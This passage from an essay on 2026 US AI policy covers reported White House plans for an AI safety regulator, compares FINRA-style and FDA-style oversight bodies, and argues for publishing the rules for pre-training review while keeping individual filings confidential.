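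The White House seems to have felt some of that pressure. Later in July, PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was exploring plans for an AI safety regulator after complaints about the recent curbs. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. In September, Gadinis's *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) called for independent standards and auditing instead of a regulator controlled by the White House. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reported that on 29 September the administration announced a further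 order and an accord with AI companies, and that the vice president praised working with companies over regulating them.

A FINRA-style body could receive confidential files before training just as an FDA-style one could. It might be able to pay experts well more easily, but the companies it supervised would have more influence over its rules. Whichever design politicians choose, they could easily copy the FDA's practice of keeping individual INDs secret while making public what an IND must contain, how long the agency has to respond and what justifies a hold. In September the White House's framework for testing AI models was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
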